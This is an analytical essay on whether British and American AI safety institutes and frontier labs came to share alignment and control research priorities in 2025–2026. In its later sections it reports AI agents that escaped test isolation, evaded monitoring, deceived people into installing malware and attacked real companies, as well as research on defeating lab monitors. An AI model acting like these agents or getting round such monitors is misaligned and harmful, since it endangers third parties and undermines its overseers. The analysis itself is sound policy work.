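### Other public programmes

UK AISI's first grant programme funded research on protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI-related risks, not on alignment, with 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4m in total, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. UK AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers grants of up to £200,000 for research on subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The Alignment Project therefore changed what UK AISI paid outsiders to study, moving it towards the labs' largest area.

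Even so, alignment grants are probably a modest part of UK AISI's spending. If UK AISI had supplied the whole £27m fund and spent it evenly over two years, the grants would be about a fifth of its £66m annual budget. The true share must be lower, since OpenAI alone provided about a fifth of the fund.

The sums in the table are not directly comparable, because they cover different periods and some include company money.

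| Programme | Sum | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, led by the UK | Over £27m from governments, companies and philanthropists | Alignment and control |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, UK | £59m | Mathematically rigorous assurances about AI systems |
| Systemic Safety Grants, UK | At most £4m | Protecting infrastructure and social systems |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, UK | £100m, plus up to £200m in company support | Detecting and countering biological threats |
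| The US centre's whole budget | $10m a year | Testing and standards |

ARIA's programme, which Transformer compared with the Alignment Project, is more than twice as large and began a year earlier. Including it shows that the British government was funding alignment-related research in 2024, before UK AISI had an alignment team. But it would not make British priorities look much more like the labs', because the programme is closest to safety by design, which labs have neglected.

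Canada took part in the Alignment Project through its own research programme. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI research institute, reported that the programme had chosen four Canadian researchers for funding, but the British announcements don't give Canada's financial contribution. The European Union has no clear equivalent, and its code of practice came without research money. The White House recommended research on interpretability and control a week before Britain launched its fund, but it didn't attach a sum either. The US centre's annual budget is about £7.5m at OpenAI's exchange rate, so paying for the British grants would have taken nearly all of its budget for more than three years.

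The largest new British sums are for security. In October 2026 the government promised UK AISI another £120m and announced the £100m biosecurity lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that a further £130m will go to two cyber-defence programmes. UK AISI's £120m is for general testing and research, so some of it may well pay for alignment. But the government set separate budgets only for biological and cyber threats, not for alignment.

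### What the companies' contributions mean

The companies' contributions could reflect a priority they share with the British government. OpenAI gave $7.5m in cash to a fund that it says it doesn't influence, when it could have spent the money on its own researchers. Paying for rival approaches would be an odd choice if it cared only about its own methods. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the grant complements the company's internal alignment work. Anthropic contributed before there were any results to take credit for.

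A sceptic could argue that the money was too small to require any change. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, called £27m a rounding error beside the trillions going into AI development, and noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850bn. The valuation comparison is a bit unfair, because a company can't spend its valuation and almost any research grant would look tiny beside one. But OpenAI's $7.5m could still be too little for its executives to have to give anything up, and it earned the company a favourable mention from the deputy prime minister.

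The biosecurity lab is a better comparison because it involves the same companies and the same government. OpenAI promised the lab £100m in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the government's description. That sum is about 18 times OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project. Anthropic promised the lab up to £100m in credits, access and technical help.

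Credits cost a company less than their listed price, so the real gap is smaller, but OpenAI's support for the lab would still cost it more than its alignment grant unless it could supply £1 of credits for less than about 6p. Biosecurity may also be a better use for donated models than alignment theory, which needs mathematicians more than credits. The comparison shows that companies will support a government's security work at least as readily as its alignment work, though not which they consider more important.

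The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, also pays for outside research through its AI Safety Fund, but alignment is only one of several subjects it funds. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a project on detecting scheming by AI agents and several on biological or cyber threats.

The most useful figure would be what each company spends on its own alignment research, including computing power. Without it, we can't tell whether a company's contribution is a serious commitment or a minor expense. For example, OpenAI's grant would add 15% to a hypothetical annual budget of $50m, but only 1% to one of $750m.

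To tell whether OpenAI's priorities had changed, we would need the share of its researchers and computing power that went to alignment in both 2024 and 2026, because a single year's budget would not show a change. A rise in that share would suggest that the grant was part of a wider shift.

The share could also have fallen. A company might cut its own theoretical research and pay outsiders to do it more cheaply. The grant would then have moved alignment research out of the lab without adding much to the total. Staff numbers for theoretical work before and after February 2026 would help to rule this out.

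A breakdown of the fund by contributor would also help, because it would show whether governments or companies paid for most of the alignment grants. Companies often give once to a project that ministers are promoting, so a second contribution, made after the publicity has faded, would be better evidence that they value the research. The second round didn't open as planned, so companies have not yet faced that decision.

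## Political support for catastrophic-risk research in the United States

The White House recommended research on interpretability and AI control in July 2025 but attached no money to it. Perhaps American leaders never really wanted the research. An argument that the US government and the labs moved apart would go like this:

1. American political leaders withdrew their support for research on catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or harm on a similar scale.
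2. This changed what government researchers could do or publish.
3. The labs did not move the same way.

The president and his advisers, the staff of the US centre, and Congress moved in different directions, so the argument is easier to test if we consider them separately.

### The first months of the Trump administration

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

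Vance's speech sent a clear political signal, but it is poor evidence about research because he did not announce a change to any research programme. Britain, like the United States, refused to sign the summit's declaration, but about a month later UK AISI said it was hiring alignment and control teams.

In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had rewritten the cooperative research agreement for members of its AI safety consortium. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected members to contribute, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Outside scientists who wanted to work with NIST would reasonably conclude that safety research was no longer welcome.

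But the new wording targeted research on discrimination and misinformation at least as much as research on catastrophes. It also didn't keep any of these subjects out for long. The consortium NIST relaunched in 2026 included a group on bias, and another group was soon studying how to monitor and contain AI agents. In 2025, American leaders stopped speaking in favour of safety research and narrowed the centre's remit, but there is little sign that they ended specific projects on catastrophic risk.

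### Why the White House took more interest in 2026

The claim that leaders withdrew their support is harder to defend for 2026. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that models capable of cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's Mythos, had severely disrupted the administration's hands-off policy. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the administration also forced Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

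This shows that leaders thought AI could cause harm. However, they were mainly worried about misuse, especially hacking, and they responded by restricting models, not by paying for research to make models safer. Trump continued to reject warnings of a wider catastrophe, repeatedly calling them a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In September he dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

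The president's advisers disagreed. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted security to play a bigger part in evaluating models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, whoever ran it. Cairncross and Bessent prevailed in the June order. Any account of White House support for this research therefore needs to specify which officials supported it and when.

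On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff but has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

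Trump gave the force the job of keeping America ahead in AI, which is not a research mandate, but it could still affect research. The White House had wanted DARPA, which Michael's office oversees, to lead a programme on AI control, so he is well placed to push for one if he wants it.

Trump has also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the White House told the Associated Press. The report is better evidence of interest than the force is, because its subject is risk. But a council can write such a report by reviewing existing research, and a single report is much less than a research programme.

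### What happened to the US centre

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was unusually well placed to bring the centre closer to the labs' alignment research, because he had worked at Anthropic and, before that, had been the lead author of OpenAI's experiment in training GPT-4 on GPT-2's judgments.

Burns's removal may not show that leaders opposed catastrophic-risk research, because some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, his former employer. If they were right, the White House was objecting to the company rather than to his field. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, is at least as closely associated with alignment research as Burns, and he was still in his post that July.

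The next director, Chris Fall, had served in the Department of Energy during Trump's first term. He resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

Political leaders also controlled what the centre could tell the public. On 5 May it announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). People familiar with the matter later said White House officials had told the centre to take it down while they finished the executive order. The agreements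 seem to have survived, since Financial Express still listed all three companies among the centre's partners in August.

In June, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the new order. By 3 August the White House had finished the testing framework that the order required, which may have removed one of the main reasons for the halt, but the centre was still not publishing assessments in November. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that in October Democrats were still asking about the unpublished framework.

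Two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer in July that, despite the halt, it was continuing its frontier model testing and research as it always had. In October the centre also helped write the government's guidance on AI agents that act without instructions. Some reports that it had stopped publishing altogether were therefore slightly exaggerated.

On the available evidence, leaders changed what the centre's researchers could publish much more than what they could study. The centre's priorities may therefore have stayed the same, even though outsiders could no longer see them. Secrecy can still make research worse, because other scientists can't check a secret test for mistakes. A lab can also more easily ignore a finding that the public never hears about.

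A later change might affect the research more. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money.

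The centre seems to have tested Mythos only days before the administration restricted the model in June, and the test results apparently had little effect on the decision. Staff with direct access to the White House might have had more influence, but they might also have found it harder to call a model dangerous or safe when the president's advisers wanted the opposite answer.

### British testers and American permission

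The White House's decisions may have affected British researchers more than American ones. An American official can interrupt UK AISI's research by persuading labs to withhold a model, without changing the institute's budget or remit.

The dispute became public in September 2026. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked the two companies to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg.

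The request came from Cairncross's office, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this was already policy for every new frontier model. That would fit the June order, which gives the US government a chance to test a model before other partners receive it.

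On this account, the White House wanted its own review to come first, not to exclude Britain. De Zoete said UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy, if it already existed, did not always keep British testers out. A delay could still do a lot of damage, because an American review could use up most of the short time outside testers get before a release.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI. "Declined" may be unfair to Anthropic, because the decision was only partly its own if the White House asked it not to share the model. It isn't clear whether the request came before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, or whether Anthropic had its own reasons for limiting the model to American organisations.

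On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. This followed weeks of talks with the US government and the labs, including meetings at Dumfries House in Scotland and the United Nations in New York (ANI, *Build machines that serve us*).

The announcement was reassuring for UK AISI but left some doubt about its access to models. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the reported American request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express noted that he did not specify all the models the institute was testing. He may have secured access to every lab's models, but his speech doesn't show that British testers had received Mythos 5.1.

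Losing access to Anthropic's models would particularly hurt research on loss of control, because UK AISI has relied on Anthropic's unreleased models to test whether models would sabotage safety research. UK AISI could still study older models or work on theory, but the White House would in effect have moved a British institute away from research it shared with an American lab.

### What Congress offered

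While the president's advisers restricted the centre, members of Congress from both parties tried to strengthen it. Congress funds an agency in two steps. An authorisation permits spending up to a set amount, and an appropriation then provides the money.

For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10m for the centre. The same spending agreement gave NIST as a whole $1.85bn, $492m more than Trump had requested, according to Federal Budget IQ. It required NIST to spend at least $55m on AI research and measurement but set no minimum for the centre.

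The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10m, about an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer puts it at about $15m and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Transformer's figure is higher because it includes a loan. The centre borrowed $10m from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, which adds $5m in 2026. UK AISI's £66m is about $88m at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its alignment grant. The table uses that rate to compare the current budget with two proposals.

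| Annual funding for the US centre | Where the figure comes from | UK AISI's £66m as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | Appropriation for 2026 | 8.8 |
| About $15m | Appropriation plus half of the loan | 5.9 |
| $20m | Bill that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 | 4.4 |
| $100m | Amendment that its sponsor withdrew, and a separate draft bill | 0.9 |

The $10m appropriation is the better figure for long-term comparisons, because a loan is not a permanent source of income, but $15m is a better guide to what the centre could do in 2026. The proposed $20m would double the appropriation but would be only a third more than the centre had that year.

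The $20m comes from a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which would write the centre into law and authorise that sum each year from 2027 to 2032. The committee approved it unanimously. Obernolte called $20m "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100m, but withdrew it, Roll Call reported. According to Transformer, this was because House rules stopped the committee from exceeding a $20m ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

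He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had also proposed $100m in a broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It stalled mainly because it would have overridden more state AI laws than most Democrats could accept. Neither the bill nor the amendment failed because lawmakers thought the centre deserved less money.

Some members of Congress were also more willing than the president to treat loss of control as a serious danger. On 13 October the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton about models that escaped test environments and evaded monitoring. They asked the administration to give the centre enough money and technical expertise to keep up with frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

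Two other bills would give the government more information about the risks. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would require labs to periodically send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, also covers internal models. Neither bill would fund research, but both would give government researchers much better evidence.

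The November elections made an increase in the centre's funding more likely, though perhaps not soon. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk. The new members take office in January 2027.

The outgoing Congress has the first chance to set the 2027 budget. The Department of Energy was still funded by a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. If the same law covers the Commerce Department, as is usual, the centre was still on its 2026 allocation. A budget agreement in December would give the new Congress little say over the centre's money until the next budget, but another stopgap could leave the decision to the Democratic majority.

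The House bill also has little time left. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress begins, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats would then control the committees, and Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would be the obvious person to lead it.

Trump could still veto a standalone bill. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so with exactly the numbers Wiblin gives, Democrats would need at least 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin therefore suggests putting the centre's money into a bill that the president can't easily veto, such as one that keeps the government open.

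That plan seems realistic because the sums are small. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended about $81bn in total and supported AI research at NIST. Even $100m for the centre would be about 0.12% of that total. It's hard to imagine Trump shutting down several departments over that amount, particularly if his own officials come to rely on the centre.

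More money might not bring the centre's priorities closer to the labs'. With $100m it might hire dozens of people to study loss of control, or do ten times as many assessments of Chinese models. Only the first would clearly do that. The committee's bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War. The choice of department could matter as much to its research as the size of its budget.

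### Whether the labs moved the other way

OpenAI openly disagreed with the White House's treatment of the centre. In June, as officials were halting the centre's public assessments, OpenAI called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, praised the sophistication of the centre's testing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to pace their work on new models because of problems such as loss of control, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him.

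These statements do not show that either company gave catastrophic risk a larger share of its own research, and OpenAI has an interest in dealing with one national tester instead of many state regulators. The growth of control research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind is better evidence that labs moved towards the subject while the president was dismissing it.

The labs did not defy the White House, though. Anthropic appears to have followed the request not to share models with Britain, and OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials. A lab may want more government research and still obey politicians who want to reduce it, especially when those politicians can block its products.

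In late September leading AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to stop AI tools from hacking into computers "in unintended ways". These are largely questions of alignment and loss of control. Trump rejected the warnings about rogue AI but asked companies to check for some of the behaviour those warnings describe.

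If the labs keep their promises, the accord could lead them to spend more on alignment evaluation. But auditors, not government scientists, would do much of the checking. In November the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the results. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asked what role government testing would have if companies relied on their own evaluation systems and outside firms. Companies can also limit what the outside firms see, or stop using them.

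In an interview on 12 October, Kupor said the government would not simply take companies' word that they had done the work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance. Verifying compliance would require people who can test frontier models, and the US centre already employs some of the best in Washington.

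## Influence, dependence and shared events as explanations

In 2025 and 2026, UK AISI and some labs came to study several of the same problems, including AI control, tests for misalignment and the containment of AI agents. One side may have persuaded the other. Governments may also have followed the labs because they depend on them for models, trained staff and some research money. Or both sides may have reacted to the same events.

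| Explanation | Expected timing | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | One side moves first and the other follows | The follower cites the leader or adopts its terms |
| Dependence | Labs move first and institutes follow | Institutes change topics when they lose staff, money or models |
| Shared events | Both sides move soon after an event | Both respond to the same failure, even without contact |

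Timing can't always separate these explanations, because a lab moving first could be evidence of either influence or dependence. Labs also learn of some events long before governments do. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki that spring, and that OpenAI officials had known but chosen not to disclose it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. If OpenAI had changed its research because of the incident, outsiders would have seen a lab change direction for no visible reason and perhaps a government follow months later. That would look like influence even though both were responding to the same event.

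### Where the idea of a safety case came from

Safety cases are a good test of influence because both governments and labs have written about them since 2024.

In August 2024 UK AISI announced a programme to sketch safety cases for future models that might be able to cause an irreversible loss of control. It had already started working on such sketches with two unnamed frontier labs.

Later that year Anthropic published three sketches of its own, about a hypothetical model capable enough to sabotage its developer's safety tests. The developer therefore has to show that the model won't or can't do so. One sketch relies on interpretability. Anthropic thought none of the three fully succeeded and made no commitment to use them, but it adopted word for word the definition of a safety case "offered by the UK AI Safety Institute".

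Anthropic took its wording from the British government, which looks like government influence, but Anthropic had already taken up the idea of safety cases. UK AISI credited the definition to a British Ministry of Defence standard. According to the August announcement, two labs had already included safety cases in their plans. Anthropic's policy mentioned "affirmative cases" for more capable models, and Google DeepMind's mentioned a "safety case with red team validation" (a red team is a group that tries to break the safeguards).

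The idea of a safety case is much older than either organisation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety engineering is therefore an obvious common source, since anyone at a lab or an institute could have read about it. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes some developers' structured documentation as "inspired by safety case approaches in other industries".

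Researchers outside both labs and government also helped adapt the idea to AI. Feakins and colleagues note that UK AISI's later work builds on a paper by Clymer and others. In October 2024 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that was working with UK AISI, published *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Marie Buhl co-wrote both that paper and UK AISI's *Safety Cases*, the latter with Hilton and colleagues. When the same people write for several organisations, it is hard to say which organisation influenced which.

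UK AISI tried to persuade the labs. In February 2025 it presented safety cases as a way for companies to carry out their safety frameworks.

OpenAI publicly adopted the approach much later. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for training frontier models, and described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" for this work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI did not claim it could already write a full safety case, so it could hardly have required one to continue training.

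By 18 November OpenAI had gone a bit further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and from there to public release. A review is not necessarily a safety case, though. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) welcomed the September guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system.

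OpenAI published its guidelines 25 months after UK AISI announced its programme, but only about two months after OpenAI's own agents attacked another company. That timing suggests the attack gave OpenAI a reason to use an idea that was already available. UK AISI may have helped make the idea familiar, but OpenAI compared its aims with safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, so it could also have found the idea there.

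Even if UK AISI did influence OpenAI, their priorities didn't necessarily converge. No post on UK AISI's blog from June 2025 to late October 2026 mentions safety cases in its title or summary. The institute may have continued the work under other headings, but its visible interest had faded by the time OpenAI's began. If one organisation passes a research problem to another and then moves on, the shares of effort they give it never come closer together.

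### Dependence on the labs' people and models

UK AISI recruited from the labs early on. When it had about 30 technical staff, it advertised its "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford" and its priority access to top models. Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, became chief technology officer in spring 2024, and Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist by October 2024. UK AISI announced in March 2025 that it was hiring an alignment team. The former lab staff arrived before that team, as one would expect if they brought the labs' interests with them.

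However, they brought their own research interests rather than whatever the labs were doing at the time. Irving's team at UK AISI worked on debate between AI systems, which he had proposed in a 2018 paper while at OpenAI. His co-authors were Paul Christiano, who later became head of AI safety at the US centre, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The three evidently shared an interest in alignment long before any government institute existed. People who leave a lab may bring ideas, such as debate, that the lab has little time for, and perhaps some leave for that reason.

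The American staff moves are even weaker evidence for dependence. Christiano's expertise is in alignment, but the US centre's official duties shifted towards cyberattacks, weapons and foreign rivals while he worked there. Collin Burns, who came from Anthropic, was director for four days, too short to change anything. Political leaders therefore seem to have shaped the centre's priorities more than the staff's backgrounds did.

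UK AISI also hired from the security services. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director, as Transformer first reported. UK AISI studies both cyberattacks and alignment, as might be expected of an institute led by someone from GCHQ with a chief scientist from Google DeepMind.

Funding explains less of any convergence than staff do. The British government pays for UK AISI, and companies contributed to the institute's grants only after it had already chosen alignment as their subject.

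Dependence on labs for access to models is more serious, but it affects some research much more than the rest. A mathematician can work on debate without a lab's models, but UK AISI's sabotage tests have relied mostly on Anthropic's cooperation. If another lab had cooperated more, UK AISI might have asked the same questions about that lab's models, so access probably affected which models it tested more than which problem it studied.

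In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described early lessons from trying to defeat the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own AI. This research depends heavily on the labs, which have to let AISI test their safeguards. But AISI had said in May 2025 that its control team would concentrate on AI that labs use internally, so it didn't choose the subject just because a lab offered access.

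The best natural test of dependence would be a long loss of access to unreleased models. If UK AISI's staff then moved to subjects that didn't need those models, dependence would explain a good deal of any convergence. The interruption in September 2026 was too short to test this, since research that UK AISI published in October must have begun before the interruption.

Another reply to the charge of dependence is that UK AISI publishes findings that the labs can't have enjoyed reading:

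- In February 2026 it announced an automated way to break through the safeguards of the best defended AI systems.
- In July it reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in its tests.
- On 28 September it published its study of GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks.
- On 23 October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack outside a simulation.

An institute afraid of losing access would probably have left at least some of this unpublished. The list is good evidence that labs don't dictate UK AISI's conclusions, but it isn't conclusive, because we don't know what the institute decided not to publish. Criticism can also be useful to a lab, which would rather UK AISI found a broken safeguard than a criminal did.

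The reply also leaves open whether labs influence which questions UK AISI studies. UK AISI could reach independent conclusions about problems that it studies only because labs made them accessible. Still, an institute set up to test frontier models would study those models even if it had no obligation to the labs, so it can focus on the labs' models without following the labs' research priorities.

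### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test communicated with one another in ways OpenAI had tried to stop, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also broken into three companies' systems during tests.

UK AISI also had an incident that month, when it gave models unrestricted internet access during a cyber test meant to involve only simulated targets. Eastern Eye reports that 10 of the 122 AI systems in the test (apparently separate runs of a small number of models) targeted real websites instead. Some used deception, including one that created false identities to persuade people to install malicious software. According to Eastern Eye, this caused no real harm, and UK AISI later accepted that it should have supervised the models more closely.

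These incidents are an unusually clear example of a shared event, because a government institute (UK AISI) and two labs had made similar mistakes at about the same time. The model whose behaviour most worried UK AISI was Anthropic's.

OpenAI first paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It isolated its test systems more strictly and monitored more of what its agents did. On 20 September, another model got onto the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the rest of the month. It resumed training on 1 October without giving the models access to the live internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Its models now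 train on stored copies of web pages and simulated sites. Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access about two weeks before OpenAI announced this change, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Organisation | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 19 August | OpenAI | Pauses some training, and strengthens isolation and monitoring | Help Net Security |
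| By late September | UK AISI | Halts some tests, suspends testing of Mythos and tightens controls | Eastern Eye |
| 16 September | OpenAI | Starts regular reports on misaligned behaviour, beginning with six cases | The Standard |
| 28 September | UK AISI | Publishes its study of unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra | AI Security Institute |
| 29 September | OpenAI | Publishes guidelines for safer training | The Indian Express |
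| 1 October | UK AISI | Describes security changes to its own evaluations | AI Security Institute |
| Around 10 October | Anthropic | Begins to restrict its newest models' internet access | InfoCom |
| 12 October | UK AISI | Publishes its view of technical best practice for frontier labs | AI Security Institute |
| 23 October | UK AISI | Publishes its investigation of Mythos 5 | AI Security Institute |

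The paper of 12 October is the clearest sign that UK AISI and the labs now had a common research agenda. It set out the technical practices that UK AISI thought labs most urgently needed, and how UK AISI would develop them with industry. OpenAI had published its own guidelines 13 days earlier, and the American guidance on agents that act without instructions came four days after the paper. UK AISI is unlikely to have written its paper in reply to OpenAI in 13 days. Because all three organisations published on the same problem within three weeks, they were much more likely to be responding to a common cause than to each other.

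Government and lab staff also drew similar lessons. In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that detecting incidents after they happened would not be enough, and called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone. Both recommended several layers of protection.

Most of these responses were changes to security and procedure, which may not affect how either side divides its research. There is better evidence about priorities from when OpenAI had to move its work into more secure computing environments. It gave safety and alignment work priority, at least for a while, and much of the rest waited. But OpenAI also needed that research to justify resuming its training, so the order may only show what it needed first.

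The incidents can't explain everything, because both sides were already studying the problem. UK AISI released software for isolating agents during tests in August 2025, and a benchmark in March 2026 that measures whether agents can escape such isolation. Google DeepMind announced its plan for controlling its own agents in June. (It is a little embarrassing that an institute with its own escape benchmark gave agents the whole internet four months later, but research and practice often don't keep pace with each other.)

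UK AISI announced its control and alignment teams even earlier, in March 2025, 16 months before the attack on Hugging Face, because safety methods were falling behind models' capabilities. People at the labs could see the same trend. A gradual trend is also a shared cause, but it is harder to tell apart from influence because it doesn't produce a burst of activity on both sides in the same month. My best guess is that this trend and a small group of researchers who had known one another's work for years explain most of the overlap in 2025. The incidents explain the burst of activity in late 2026.

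### Whether agreement made in an emergency lasts

Part of the response has already ended, as OpenAI's second pause lasted less than two weeks. Among the precautions that remain, the extra monitoring alone adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. Before OpenAI cut its training off from the internet, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler doubted that the benefits would justify the burden for a company doing so alone. He thought that separating data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere.

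OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. In September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for continued rapid development. If a rival takes fewer precautions and has no visible incident, OpenAI's executives will find it harder to defend their own precautions.

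The agreement could also weaken if isolation worked well enough to stop agents from reaching other people's computers. Labs and governments would then have fewer emergencies to discuss, although the models might be no better aligned than before. Research on isolation could continue as routine security work while interest in alignment fell.

However, some of the changes will be hard to reverse. OpenAI has already paid to build a large stored collection of web content for its models to train on, so it would gain less from reconnecting them to the web. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The incidents are also unlikely to stop soon. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

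Not every precaution depends on an emergency, either. Anthropic says its decision to delay the first stage of training for new models by six weeks was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it's true, its concern may continue after the summer's events are forgotten.

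The same article describes a proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that could make the shared interest more durable. They want common standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it could do far more than they can understand. Before a model passed a set capability threshold, its developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people could still monitor how the model works, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

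Under such a rule, no lab could train a more capable model without monitoring, so every lab would have a lasting commercial reason to study it. Research that began as a response to an emergency would become a regular business expense.

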